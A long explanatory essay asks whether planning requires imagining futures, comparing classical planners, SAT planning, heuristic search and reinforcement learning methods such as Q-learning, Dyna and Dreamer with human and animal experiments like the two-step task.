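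Partial-order planners, which Geffner describes as the state of the art in the early 1990s, work in neither direction. They search through unfinished plans and fix the order of two actions only when they have to. If the robot must ring the vault's owner before opening the door, such a planner can put both "ring owner" and "take key" before "open door" without deciding which of those two comes first. Sutton and Barto call this plan-space planning, because each search step turns one plan into another rather than one state of the world into another. Partial-order planners worked poorly on large problems because there were too many choices to make and too little to guide them.

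### A plan as a logical formula

In 1992 Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed writing a planning problem as a single formula of propositional logic. A satisfiability (SAT) solver then looks for an assignment of "true" or "false" to each variable that makes the formula true.

To look for a three-step plan for the vault, we need a variable for each of the six facts at each of four moments, such as "door open after two steps", and one for each of the three actions at each of three steps. That makes 33 variables. The formula has the form

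$$I_0 \wedge T_0 \wedge T_1 \wedge T_2 \wedge G_3.$$

$I_0$ describes the start, and $G_3$ requires the goal to hold after three steps. Each $T_i$ links one moment to the next. For example, the robot can open the door only if it has the key, the door is open afterwards if the robot opens it, and a shut door stays shut otherwise. In *Planning and SAT*, Rintanen (2021) states the theorem behind the method: a formula of this kind with $t$ steps can be made true if and only if some sequence of $t$ actions reaches the goal. A planner can therefore try one step, then two, then three, and so on until the solver succeeds.

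The solver can work out the steps in any order. The robot starts without the key, so it can't open the door at the first step. The door is therefore still shut after one step, and the robot can't enter at the first or second step. It has to be in the vault after three steps, so it must enter at the third. The door must be open by then, so the robot must open it at the second step, and to do that it must take the key at the first. The solver finds this plan without guessing, much as people solve easy Sudokus by filling in whatever the rest of the puzzle forces.

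Kautz and Selman first offered the idea as a source of interesting problems for SAT solvers, and it didn't look like a practical way to plan. By 1996 it was competitive with other planners. It did very badly in the 2000 planning competition, but in 2004 a version called Satplan won the track for optimal planning by a wide margin. Kautz attributes the change to better SAT solvers and to competition problems that had become harder in a way that suited the method. On an airport problem with about 250,000 variables and 13.8 million clauses, two solvers from 1997 failed, one from 2001 took 847 seconds, and one from 2004 took 13 seconds. The method still has to write out the whole formula first, which may take more memory than any machine has.

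A SAT solver does the same kind of work whether the formula describes a vault or a Sudoku grid, so the difference between planning and other search must lie in the problem. Kautz argues that planning problems differ from other combinatorial search problems because they have a regular structure. The same facts recur at each moment, and the same rules connect actions to their preconditions and effects. Moerland and colleagues equate planning with search, but their framework covers only methods that look for the best behaviour in a Markov decision process, so it excludes planning as satisfiability.

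### Breaking a task into known parts

People know that making dinner consists of choosing a dish, shopping and cooking, and that shopping consists of writing a list, going to the shop and paying, so they seldom plan a dinner by considering everything their hands could do. Hierarchical task networks give a planner the same kind of knowledge about tasks. The planner starts with a task such as "get into the vault" and uses methods that someone has supplied to replace it with subtasks, such as "get the key", "open the door" and "go in". It then does the same for "get the key", for which it may have one method for a key on a hook and another for a key in a drawer. It stops when only basic actions are left.

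Planners of this type vary in how much they simulate. Some break tasks down in the order the robot will carry them out and update a predicted state as they go to check whether a method applies. But the supplied methods replace much of the simulation that would otherwise be needed. If a planner had only one method for each task, and each method always worked, it would just look up its plan, like a robot whose builder has stored "take, open, enter". Decomposition is therefore weaker evidence against the simulate-and-select definition than regression or satisfiability, because a defender can say that whoever wrote the methods did the imagining.

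### Is forward imagining necessary?

Regression and planning as satisfiability are harder to reconcile with the definition. A forward planner, a regression planner and a SAT planner can all start from the same description of the vault and return the same three actions. If planning requires running a model forward from the present, then only the forward planner has planned, and a program that won a planning competition doesn't count as planning. It seems better to conclude that planning doesn't require imagining forward.

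A defender of the definition can reply that "imagining" should cover any use of knowledge about what actions do. The regression planner uses the knowledge that going through an open door puts the robot in the vault, and the SAT planner's formula encodes the same knowledge. Geffner defines planning this broadly, calling it "the model-based approach to action selection" and contrasting it with responses built in by a designer or learned by the agent through trial and error. Sutton and Barto's definition is about as broad, covering any computation that produces a policy from a model.

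But if every use of a world model counts as imagining, "imagines futures" means no more than "uses a world model", and we might as well say that. The definition was attractive because it specified how planning happens. Under the broad reading, it no longer distinguishes Monte Carlo tree search, which runs through possible futures one at a time, from a method that starts at the goal and never runs through them.

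Planning may require prediction even if it does not require simulation. Each of these planners returns a course of action because, according to its model, those actions reach the goal. Given different facts about doors and keys, it would have returned something else. The SAT planner even produces the full predicted future, since, as Rintanen notes, an assignment that makes the formula true gives every state the plan would pass through. But this claim is weaker than the original definition, which requires comparing simulated alternatives. The SAT solver stops at the first assignment that works, which gives both the plan and the prediction.

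### Why no planner can examine every future

Since each added fact doubles the number of states, a task with 100 facts has more than $10^{30}$ of them. Geffner considers a computer that generates ten million states a second. It would need about four million billion years to generate them all, roughly 300,000 times the age of the universe.

This problem extends beyond planners that go through states one by one. Bylander proved that deciding whether a classical planning task has a plan is "PSPACE-complete". PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists think that no such method exists. Bylander stresses that his results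 don't depend on the type of planner, so they still apply if a planner searches in a different direction or uses a SAT solver.

Planning is difficult partly because even the shortest plan can be enormously long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one, $n$ discs take $2^n - 1$ moves, which is over a billion for thirty discs. For tasks like this, the formula a SAT planner builds also becomes enormous, although Rintanen notes that most classes of planning problems have plans of manageable length.

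Bylander argues that a program can determine whether a plan exists with a limited amount of memory, even when the plan could be too long to write down. To check whether a plan of up to a billion steps leads from one state to another, the program tries every possible state as a halfway point. For each one, it checks whether the state can be reached within half a billion steps and whether the end can be reached from there within another half a billion. It splits each of those checks in the same way, and after about thirty rounds it only has to check whether a single action leads from one state to the next. The program never has to store more than about thirty halfway points at a time, though it would take an extremely long time to finish. It neither simulates forward from the start nor works back from the goal.

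Planning can be hard even when the actions are simple. Bylander's result holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. With one of each, the exact difficulty is still unknown, according to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* by Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026). They used a SAT solver to study how long the shortest plan can be in such tasks. A task with six true-or-false variables, and therefore 64 states, can require up to 39 actions. Confirming that none requires more took about two weeks on a single processor core.

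Bylander found these results discouraging for general-purpose planning. Geffner is more optimistic, because the results show only that no planner can solve every problem efficiently, and a planner that solves many problems from many areas would still be useful. Competitions test for this by giving planners problems from areas their designers have never seen. I think Geffner is right about what the results rule out, but they still mean that planners need a way to ignore most futures.

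### How heuristics replace simulation

A heuristic is a quick estimate, $h(s)$, of how much it will cost to reach the goal from state $s$. Geffner illustrates its use with a route from Los Angeles to New York. Dijkstra's algorithm first finds the shortest routes to all the cities that are closer to Los Angeles than New York is, including Mexico City, because it takes no account of where the goal is. The A* algorithm picks the state with the lowest value of

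$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s),$$

where $g(s)$ is the cost of getting to $s$ from the start. With the straight-line distance to New York as $h$, Mexico City looks like a bad start. If $h$ is 0 everywhere, A* is just Dijkstra's algorithm. If $h$ is exactly right, A* goes straight to the goal without any search. In between, A* still finds an optimal plan as long as $h$ never overestimates the remaining cost. With good heuristics, programs have found optimal solutions to Rubik's Cube, which has more than $10^{19}$ states, after examining a tiny fraction of them.

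A map provides its own heuristic, but a general-purpose planner has to find one for each new problem. A common method is to simplify the problem by assuming that actions never delete facts. Suppose a robot has to fetch a painting from the vault and return to the corridor. The real plan has five steps: take the key, open the door, enter, take the painting and leave. In the simplified problem, "robot in corridor" stays true when the robot enters the vault, so the robot is in both places at once and never has to leave. The simplified plan therefore has four steps, and the planner uses 4 as its estimate of the number of steps to the goal.

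Finding a plan is much easier in the simplified problem because no action can undo the work of another. If one list of actions achieves one goal and a second list achieves another, the planner can join the lists together in either order. It does this again for each state it wants to evaluate. (The resulting plan may contain unnecessary steps, so the estimate can be too high, and A* may then miss the optimal plan.)

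A planner can also use the simplified plan to choose which actions to consider. An action is "helpful" if it is possible in the present state and appears in the simplified plan. In one of Geffner's examples with three blocks, only two of the six possible moves in one state are helpful, so a planner can ignore the other four without simulating them. It may miss a solution this way, but the shortcut usually helps. Geffner suggests that something similar may help explain why people playing chess consider far fewer moves than programs do.

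In that example, the planner needs to look only one step ahead. It tries each move in the model, takes the one with the lowest estimate, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. Most of the foresight is in the estimate, which comes from planning in a world where objects can be in two places at once. A defender of the simulate-and-select definition could count this as imagining, but the imagined futures are often impossible.

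A planner that looks only one step ahead may reach a state from which every move looks worse, or go round in circles. The Learning Real-Time A* algorithm deals with this by correcting its estimates as it goes. Before moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$, it replaces its estimate $h(s)$ with the cost of the move plus $h(s')$. If there are no dead ends, it eventually reaches the goal. If the original estimates were never too high, and it starts again many times while keeping its corrected estimates, it eventually follows an optimal path. It still looks only one step ahead, but by then its stored estimates are good enough to guide it.

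## How does planning differ from reinforcement learning?

Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, say that with Learning Real-Time A*, planning researchers had discovered the principles of model-based reinforcement learning. In this kind of learning, a program learns from reward with the help of a world model. Model-free reinforcement learning uses no world model, and it contrasts most sharply with planning.

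### Choosing well without a model

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a standard model-free method. The program keeps a table with a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. Whenever it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

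The bracketed term is the gap between the new estimate and the old one. The new estimate is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap the program closes.

Suppose the robot in the corridor gets a reward of 1 for entering the vault, $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and every entry starts at 0. The robot blunders about until it happens to take the key, open the door and go in. Only the entry for going in changes. If it then repeats the three actions from the start, opening the door gains some value too:

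$$\begin{aligned} Q(\text{door open},\ \text{enter}) &\leftarrow 0 + 0.5\,(1 + 0 - 0) = 0.5 \\ Q(\text{has key},\ \text{open}) &\leftarrow 0 + 0.5\,(0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0) = 0.225 \end{aligned}$$

On the third run, the value of taking the key rises to about 0.1. If the robot keeps trying every action in every state, and lowers $\alpha$ at a suitable rate, the three values settle at 1, 0.9 and 0.81, the same values the Bellman equation gave. The robot can then reach the vault by looking up its current state and taking the action with the highest value. It doesn't predict future states, either while learning the values or while using them.

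Q-learning does predict future reward, such as the 0.81 for taking the key. On a loose reading of the simulate-and-select definition, it therefore predicts the results of its actions and chooses by those predictions. The definition excludes Q-learning only if "results" means what the world will be like, and not only how good it will be.

This difference matters when something changes. Suppose the owner replaces the lock, so the key no longer opens the door. A planner stops fetching the key once someone corrects its model. A Q-learning robot can't be corrected this way, because nothing in its table connects the key with the door. It will keep fetching the key until enough failures at the door have lowered that action's value.

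### Models and stored solutions

Moerland and colleagues consider two ways to separate planning from reinforcement learning. One is by the type of access each has to the world's dynamics. Planners have a model, which gives them reversible access. A robot learning in a real corridor has irreversible access, although someone may put it back at the start.

The other distinction is what the program keeps. A *local* solution covers only some states and is temporary, like a search tree that a chess program builds for one move and then discards. A *global* solution is a permanent store of estimates for all states, like the Q-learning table. The two distinctions tend to go together, because a program that can't simulate from its present state needs something stored for every state it might encounter.

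However, the two criteria don't always agree. Value iteration, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, gives every state a value of 0 and then repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all of them. In the vault example, each pass carries value one step further back from the goal, so three passes produce the values that Q-learning reaches by trial and error, without the robot moving. Value iteration uses a model, which suggests planning, but it stores a global solution, which suggests reinforcement learning.

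AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is another mixed case. Its programmers gave it the rules, so it has a perfect model of each game, and it picks its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. A neural network guides which moves the search tries and estimates how good the resulting positions are. The search results then become training examples for the network, which AlphaZero keeps after discarding the tree.

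Moerland and colleagues classify methods first by whether they store a global solution. Any method that does is reinforcement learning, and it is model-based or model-free depending on whether it uses a model. Planning uses a model and stores only a local solution. Value iteration and AlphaZero therefore count as model-based reinforcement learning. A program that learns a model and plans with it, but stores no global solution, counts as planning rather than reinforcement learning, even though it learns.

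This classification is a sensible way to organise a survey, and it fits how researchers talk about AlphaZero, but it has an odd consequence as an account of planning. A chess program that uses plain tree search counts as a planner, but it no longer counts as one once it has a network that stores what its searches found, even though it still searches before every move. This happens because the classification sorts whole algorithms, while the simulate-and-select definition describes how a choice is made. AlphaZero fits that definition when it chooses moves, and it also learns from reward.

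### Planning in the background

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of planning by when an agent uses its model. In *decision-time planning*, the agent uses the model to choose its behaviour as it acts. In *background planning*, it uses the model to improve itself while it isn't interacting with the world.

Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, is the classic example of background planning. Its simplest version repeats four steps:

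1. Take an action and observe the reward and the next state.
2. Apply the Q-learning rule to what happened.
3. Record in the model that this action in this state had this result.
4. Pick some states and actions from the past at random, ask the model for their results, and apply the Q-learning rule to those as well.

Sutton and Barto tried this in a maze with 47 squares. Without the fourth step, the program took about 25 runs to find a near-optimal route. With five simulated steps for every real one, it took about five runs, and with fifty, about three. Without simulation, value spreads back from the goal by one square per run, as in the vault example, but simulation can spread it most of the way back to the start while the program is still exploring near it.

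It isn't obvious that Dyna imagines anything. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that in this simple case, where every action has one fixed result, simulating a step is equivalent to *experience replay*, in which a program stores past events and learns from them again. Moerland and colleagues also call the line between simulation and replay thin. A model clearly goes beyond memory only when it predicts something the program hasn't observed, such as the result of an action it has never tried in a given state.

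### Agents that imagine first and act later

MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns a model of its game and runs a tree search on it before each move, so it plans at decision time. As Murphy explains, MuZero's designers trained the model to predict the rewards, values and good actions that the search needs. The model doesn't predict what the board or screen will look like. A model that has to predict whole images may spend much of its capacity on the background, because the background fills most of the picture.

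PlaNet also plans at decision time. Its successor, Dreamer, has a similar world model but uses it for background planning. During training, the world model generates imagined futures in which Dreamer's policy picks the actions. A second network estimates the reward that will follow each imagined state, and the policy becomes more likely to take actions that turned out better than estimated. In the real environment, Dreamer takes the action its policy outputs without first imagining futures.

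*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) compared the third version of Dreamer with three model-free programs in Minecraft, where finding a diamond takes a long series of preparations. After 100 million steps, Dreamer's average score was 9.1, and the others scored 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1. Every Dreamer agent found at least one diamond during training, while none of the model-free agents did.

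Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, went further with Dreamer 4, which learns without playing the game. They trained its world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and its policy to imitate the players, then improved the policy in imagination, that is, by reinforcement learning inside the world model. They tested it in the real game for 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new world. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of them and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. That is a low rate, since experienced human players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, but no earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings. Training in imagination made the policy faster and more successful than it had been after imitation alone, and helped most with the hardest items.

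Dreamer imagines futures during training rather than when it acts. In training, Dreamer 4 compared imagined futures that started from scenes in the recordings, and these comparisons changed its policy through many small adjustments. When it swings its pickaxe, it follows that policy without comparing the futures in which it swings with those in which it doesn't. Similarly, a driver might often rehearse in her mind what to do if her car skids, and then steer correctly when it does. She prepared by imagining, but it would be odd to say that she planned that turn of the wheel.

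When interpreting experiments, it is easy to overlook whether an agent looks ahead while acting or only while training. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) trained the second version of Dreamer and two model-free programs to collect apples from patches that yield less the longer an agent stays. Dreamer's decisions about when to leave fitted the theoretical optimum, which they attributed to its ability to anticipate. But this version of Dreamer looks 15 steps ahead to train its policy, and it need not be anticipating anything when it uses that policy to leave a patch.

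Neither decision-time planning nor background planning is always better. In *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2022) compared them in settings that call for fast responses. Background planning did better in simple textbook versions of the two methods, but modern decision-time planners could match or beat it, including when the agent had to transfer what it had learned to a new task.

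### What world models are for in 2026

Both uses are still common. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes some robots that plan with a learned model before each action, and others whose engineers refine a policy inside the model so that they can run fewer costly trials on real machines. Some agents built on language models use a separate simulator to predict outcomes, such as what a website will do after a click. Others learn to make such predictions themselves as part of learning to act.

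Zhu also describes systems that use prediction in a different order. Let $h$ be what an agent has seen and done so far, $g$ its task, $a$ its next action and $o'$ what it will see next. The probability of an action and an observation together can be split in two ways:

$$p(o', a \mid h, g) = \pi(a \mid h, g)\; p(o' \mid h, a, g) = p(o' \mid h, g)\; p(a \mid h, o', g).$$

The middle expression describes an agent that picks an action and then predicts what it will see. The one on the right describes an agent that first predicts what it will see and then infers which action would bring that about. A robot that had learned from recordings of people opening doors might generate an image of the door standing open and infer that it should turn the key. It imagines a future and acts to bring it about, but it doesn't have to compare that future with any other. (The image may also show something the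 robot can't do.)

A world model can improve an agent's choices even when the agent never uses it to generate a future. Fast-WAM learns to predict video frames and actions together but produces only actions when it acts, and it does about as well as systems that also generate the future. Zhu suggests that the benefit of prediction may come from the representations a network acquires while learning to predict. Similarly, Hafner and colleagues found that policies that only imitated human players did better when built on Dreamer 4's world model than when built on a general vision-language model. Showing that a system has a good world model is therefore not enough to show that it plans.

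### Direct and amortised optimisation

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a LessWrong post by Beren, offers more general terms. *Direct optimisation* solves a problem by comparing options when the problem comes up. *Amortised optimisation* reuses the results of past optimisation, stored in a function that maps problems directly to answers. Building the function takes a lot of computation, but each use takes little.

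Beren's formulas are about statistical inference, and one reader found them confusing and suggested writing direct optimisation simply as picking the option that scores best. For an agent in state $s$, that gives

$$a_{\text{direct}}(s) = \underset{a \in A}{\arg\max}\; \hat{R}(s,a),$$

where $A$ is the set of available actions and $\hat{R}(s,a)$ is an estimate, worked out on the spot, of how good action $a$ would be. The amortised version is

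$$\phi^* = \underset{\phi}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a^*) \sim D}\big[L(a^*, f_\phi(s))\big], \qquad a_{\text{amortised}}(s) = f_{\phi^*}(s).$$

The dataset $D$ contains past situations, each paired with a good action $a^*$. The function $f_\phi$, usually a neural network with adjustable settings $\phi$, outputs an action for each situation, and $L$ measures how far these actions are from the good ones. The "arg min" is over the settings, so the optimising is finished before the new situation arises. Reinforcement learning has no list of good actions to copy, so methods like Q-learning use estimates instead.

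Another reader gave an example from language models. If a second program can score answers, a model can write many answers and return the highest-scoring one, which is direct optimisation. Its developers can instead train it on the scores until its first answer is usually good, which is amortised optimisation.

Beren broadly identifies direct optimisation with model-based reinforcement learning and amortised optimisation with model-free. Dreamer doesn't fit, because it uses a world model but acts from a stored policy. As Zhu puts it, training in simulation amortises the optimisation into the policy. Whether a system has a model and when it does its optimising are separate questions:

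| | Compares options when acting | Acts from stored results |
|---|---|---|
| **World model** | PlaNet, MuZero, AlphaZero | Value iteration, Dyna, Dreamer |
| **No world model** | Writing many answers and returning the best | Q-learning |

(Q-learning does compare actions when it acts, but the numbers it compares come from storage.)

One practical sign of direct optimisation is that more time per decision helps. A chess program that uses tree search can play better if it has ten minutes for a move instead of one. A purely amortised program can't use the extra time. It improves with more training, and Beren expects it would need to train on millions of games, whereas a search program needs only the rules and enough computing power.

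Many strong systems combine planning and reinforcement learning. In AlphaZero, for example, a network suggests moves for the search to examine. Beren thinks people do the same, acting mostly on autopilot and deliberating when a problem is new and important. Some writers have described wisdom as largely amortised optimisation. We can't tell how a network works inside just from how it was trained, because model-free agents can learn to plan, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes.

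### Storing predictions of future states

The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, falls between Q-learning and planning. It is a table of how often an agent that follows a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ can expect to visit each other state $\tilde{s}$, with later visits counting for less:

$$M^{\pi}(s,\tilde{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_{t+1} = \tilde{s}) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

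The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the agent is in $\tilde{s}$ and 0 otherwise. An agent can learn this table much as it learns Q-values, by treating each arrival in $\tilde{s}$ as a reward of 1.

If the robot's policy is to take the key, open the door and go in, its entries from the start are 1 for having the key, 0.9 for the open door and 0.81 for the vault. To get the value of the policy, the robot multiplies each entry by the reward for that state and adds up the results:

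$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{\tilde{s}} M^{\pi}(s,\tilde{s})\,R(\tilde{s}).$$

With a reward of 1 for the vault and nothing else, this gives 0.81, as before. If the owner fits an alarm that gives opening the door a reward of −2, the value becomes 0.81 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.99. The robot can immediately calculate that its usual routine is no longer worthwhile, whereas a Q-learning robot would have to set off the alarm to find out.

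The table's usefulness depends on the policy it is based on. If the robot never goes into a side room, the entry for that room is 0, even if the room is one step away and the owner offers a reward for visiting it. In Murphy's example maze, an agent wandering at random can expect about six discounted visits to a neighbouring square, while one that follows the best route can expect one. If the owner changes the lock, the table still includes a visit to the vault until the robot relearns the table's entries.

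An agent can partly get around this by storing tables for several policies. When its rewards change, it works out what each action would be worth under each policy and takes the action with the highest value. If the new rewards are a suitable mixture of ones it trained on, the result is at least as good as any of the stored policies. Similarly, a traveller who knows which stations each railway line serves can compare where the lines go and pick one for today's errand, without imagining each journey stop by stop.

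Her choice has most of what the definition asks for. She compares options by where they lead and by what she wants today. Only simulation is missing, because she remembers where the lines go and doesn't have to work it out. A related kind of model makes the connection with simulation closer still. It gives the probability of finding the agent in state $\tilde{s}$ at a random future moment, and satisfies

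$$\mu(\tilde{s} \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{T}(\tilde{s} \mid s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\mu(\tilde{s} \mid s',a')\big].$$

If $\gamma$ is 0, only $\mathcal{T}$ remains, which is an ordinary one-step world model. As $\gamma$ rises, each prediction reaches further ahead. A program can also simulate the future in very long steps by predicting where one policy would take it and then where another would take it from there.

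### A difference of kind or of degree?

The amount of simulation can vary just as smoothly. A program can simulate $H$ steps and use stored values for everything after that:

$$\underset{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k r_k + \gamma^H \max_{a} Q(s_H, a)\right].$$

When $H$ is large, the agent plans by simulation and the stored values hardly matter. When $H$ is 0, it takes the action with the highest stored value, as Q-learning does.

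Combining a little planning with a little learning can be enough. With a horizon of two steps, all nine of the planning robot's sequences scored 0. After a single successful run, the Q-learning table gives 0.5 to entering through an open door. If the robot uses that value at the end of its two-step simulations, "take, open" scores 0.9² × 0.5 = 0.405, and the other eight sequences still score 0. The table alone would not have helped at that stage, because every action at the start had a value of 0.

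This supports treating the difference as one of degree. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a post that summarises Beren's idea, does this by describing direct and amortised optimisation as two ends of a spectrum. The simulate-and-select definition would then describe one end, and it would be more useful to ask how much of AlphaZero's move comes from its search and how much from its network than to ask whether AlphaZero plans.

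People who want planning to differ in kind from reinforcement learning can define it as simulating futures at the moment of choice. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* takes roughly this approach, since its account of planning deliberately leaves out background planning. This definition gives a clearer test, but it implies that Dyna and Dreamer never plan, whereas Sutton and Barto would say that they spend most of the time between actions planning.

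The definition works better if it applies to individual choices and allows for degrees of planning, including none. A choice is planned to the extent that it depends on predictions, made for that choice, of what the world will be like. Q-learning's choices are not planned at all because it makes no such predictions. Dreamer compares predicted futures during training, but the actions it takes afterward are no more planned than the driver's turn of the wheel.

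One way to check whether a system is planning is to change one thing and watch its next choice. Psychologists do roughly this when they use a "two-step" experiment to look for planning in people. Suppose the key no longer fits the lock. If someone corrects a decision-time planner's model of the lock, the planner can immediately leave the key on its hook, whereas Dreamer would need to train again first. A robot with a successor representation would still fetch the key, though it would respond immediately to the alarm, because the alarm changes only the value of an open door.

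## Do people and animals plan by imagining futures?

Psychologists can change what an action is worth to a rat and see whether the rat takes this into account. In an outcome devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for another. The experimenter then spoils one flavour, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers, and returns the rat to the levers without any pellets. A rat that knows which lever brings which flavour will avoid the lever for the spoiled one. A rat that relies on stored values will press both as before, because pressing a lever has never brought it a spoiled pellet. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) reports that animals respond to the change early in training but may keep pressing as before after a lot of practice.

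Edward Tolman had reached a similar view in the 1940s by watching rats in mazes. His rats explored freely and later used what they had learned to reach a goal efficiently. A Q-learning robot would gain nothing from exploring a maze without rewards, since every value in its table would stay at 0. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a human version of this test by Gläscher and colleagues, who taught people where their first choices would lead and only then told them what the final states were worth. Good choices at that point could only come from a model. People made them, but soon relied on the model much less.

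### The two-step task

A devaluation test yields one result per animal. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that tests for something similar on every trial. The task has since become the most influential test of planning in people.

The participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, while B does the reverse. Psychologists call the more likely result a common transition and the other a rare one. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. The chances of a payout drift slowly, so the participant has to keep learning, but the 70 and 30 per cent chances of reaching each screen stay fixed.

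Suppose a participant chooses A, lands on the blue screen by a rare transition, and wins money there. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A was followed by a reward. A planner reasons that the blue screen is now worth more, and that B is the better way to get there. If the planner valued both screens at 0.5 and now raises blue to 0.7, the two symbols are worth

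$$\begin{aligned} A &: 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.56 \\ B &: 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.64. \end{aligned}$$

After a common transition, both learners respond to a reward in the same way, so only the rare transitions separate them:

| What happened after choosing A | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | more likely to repeat A | more likely to repeat A |
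| Common transition, no reward | less likely | less likely |
| Rare transition, reward | more likely | less likely |
| Rare transition, no reward | less likely | more likely |

Daw and colleagues gave 17 people 201 trials each and found both patterns. Taken individually, 14 people showed the model-free effect of reward, 10 showed the planner's sensitivity to the type of transition, and 7 showed both. The researchers then fitted a model in which each person values an action by a weighted average,

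$$Q = w\,Q_{\text{model-based}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}.$$

The median $w$ was 0.39. The model mixes the two values in every choice, so this doesn't mean that people planned 39 per cent of their choices. Brain scans also showed a mixture in the ventral striatum, a region that the researchers had expected to reflect only model-free learning.

### Habits that look like plans

Akam and colleagues showed that a learner can produce the planner's pattern of choices without planning. One of their simulated learners uses the last trial as a cue. It learns by trial and error to choose B after a reward on the blue screen and A after a reward on the pink one. Another learner estimates which screen is currently better and makes a fixed choice for each. Both are model-free in the sense that they choose without working out where A and B lead.

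The original task also gives people little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials, a simple model-free learner on 55.8 per cent, and random choice on 50 per cent. When they tested a simplified version with larger differences between good and bad options, planning won on 64.9 per cent of trials and model-free learning on 59.4 per cent. But in that version, even the simple model-free learner can appear to plan under the usual analysis, which compares each choice with the one before. An additional correction removes this error, but the learner that uses the last trial as a cue can still appear to plan.

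The effect of instructions is some evidence that people do more than follow cues. In an experiment reported in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, 21 people weren't told which feature of their first choice determined what came next. As a group, they showed model-free learning but no sign of planning. We would expect this if planning in this task depends on knowing where the choices lead. A learner that only needed to connect the last trial with the next choice could have managed without being told.

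### Plans that look like habits

The opposite mistake is also possible. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, simulated planners that misunderstood the task. One kind learned a lot from outcomes after common transitions and little from outcomes after rare ones. A reward after a common transition makes this planner much more likely to repeat its choice, while a reward after a rare transition makes it only slightly less likely to do so. On average, rewards encourage repetition, so the standard analysis counts the planner as partly model-free.

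Their human participants seemed similarly confused. The median weight on planning was 0.76 or 0.79 when a story about magic carpets or spaceships explained why rare transitions happen. It was 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a larger one with abstract instructions. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, concluded that well-instructed people show little, if any, simple model-free influence.

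That conclusion is probably too strong. When other researchers gave the magic-carpet story to 59 people, they found a mixture again. Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, also found that people learn from rewards in ways they know to be useless. Their participants chose between colours, knew that the side of the screen didn't matter, and had to pass a quiz on the rules. They were still slightly more likely to choose the same side after a reward, even when both colours were new. Three days of practice didn't end the habit, and the same pattern appeared in the data from Feher da Silva and Hare's story-based task.

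Even if everyone understood the two-step task, it would also be limited to showing that people use a model, not that they imagine futures at the moment of choice. As soon as the money appears, a participant could work out that B is now the better choice, store that conclusion, and look it up on the next trial. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite evidence that people simulate when they receive rewards and during rest, as well as when they choose. Simulating at reward or during rest would be background planning, as in Dyna.

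### Looking ahead in the hippocampus

To find out when animals look ahead, researchers have recorded from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. Each of its *place cells* fires mainly when a rat is in a particular place. By recording many of these cells at once, researchers can estimate which place they represent from moment to moment, which isn't always where the rat is. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, the represented position sweeps ahead along the paths the rat could take. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that the represented position can alternate between two upcoming paths eight times a second, spending about 125 milliseconds on each.

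This looks like a planner comparing two simulated futures, but the underlying circuit may alternate all the time, whether or not the rat has a choice to make. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, analysed recordings of rats in a similar maze and found the same left-right alternation at corners where the rat could turn only one way. Activity in the entorhinal cortex, which feeds into the hippocampus, alternated first. They also point out that the sweeps Kay and colleagues recorded didn't predict which path the rat would take.

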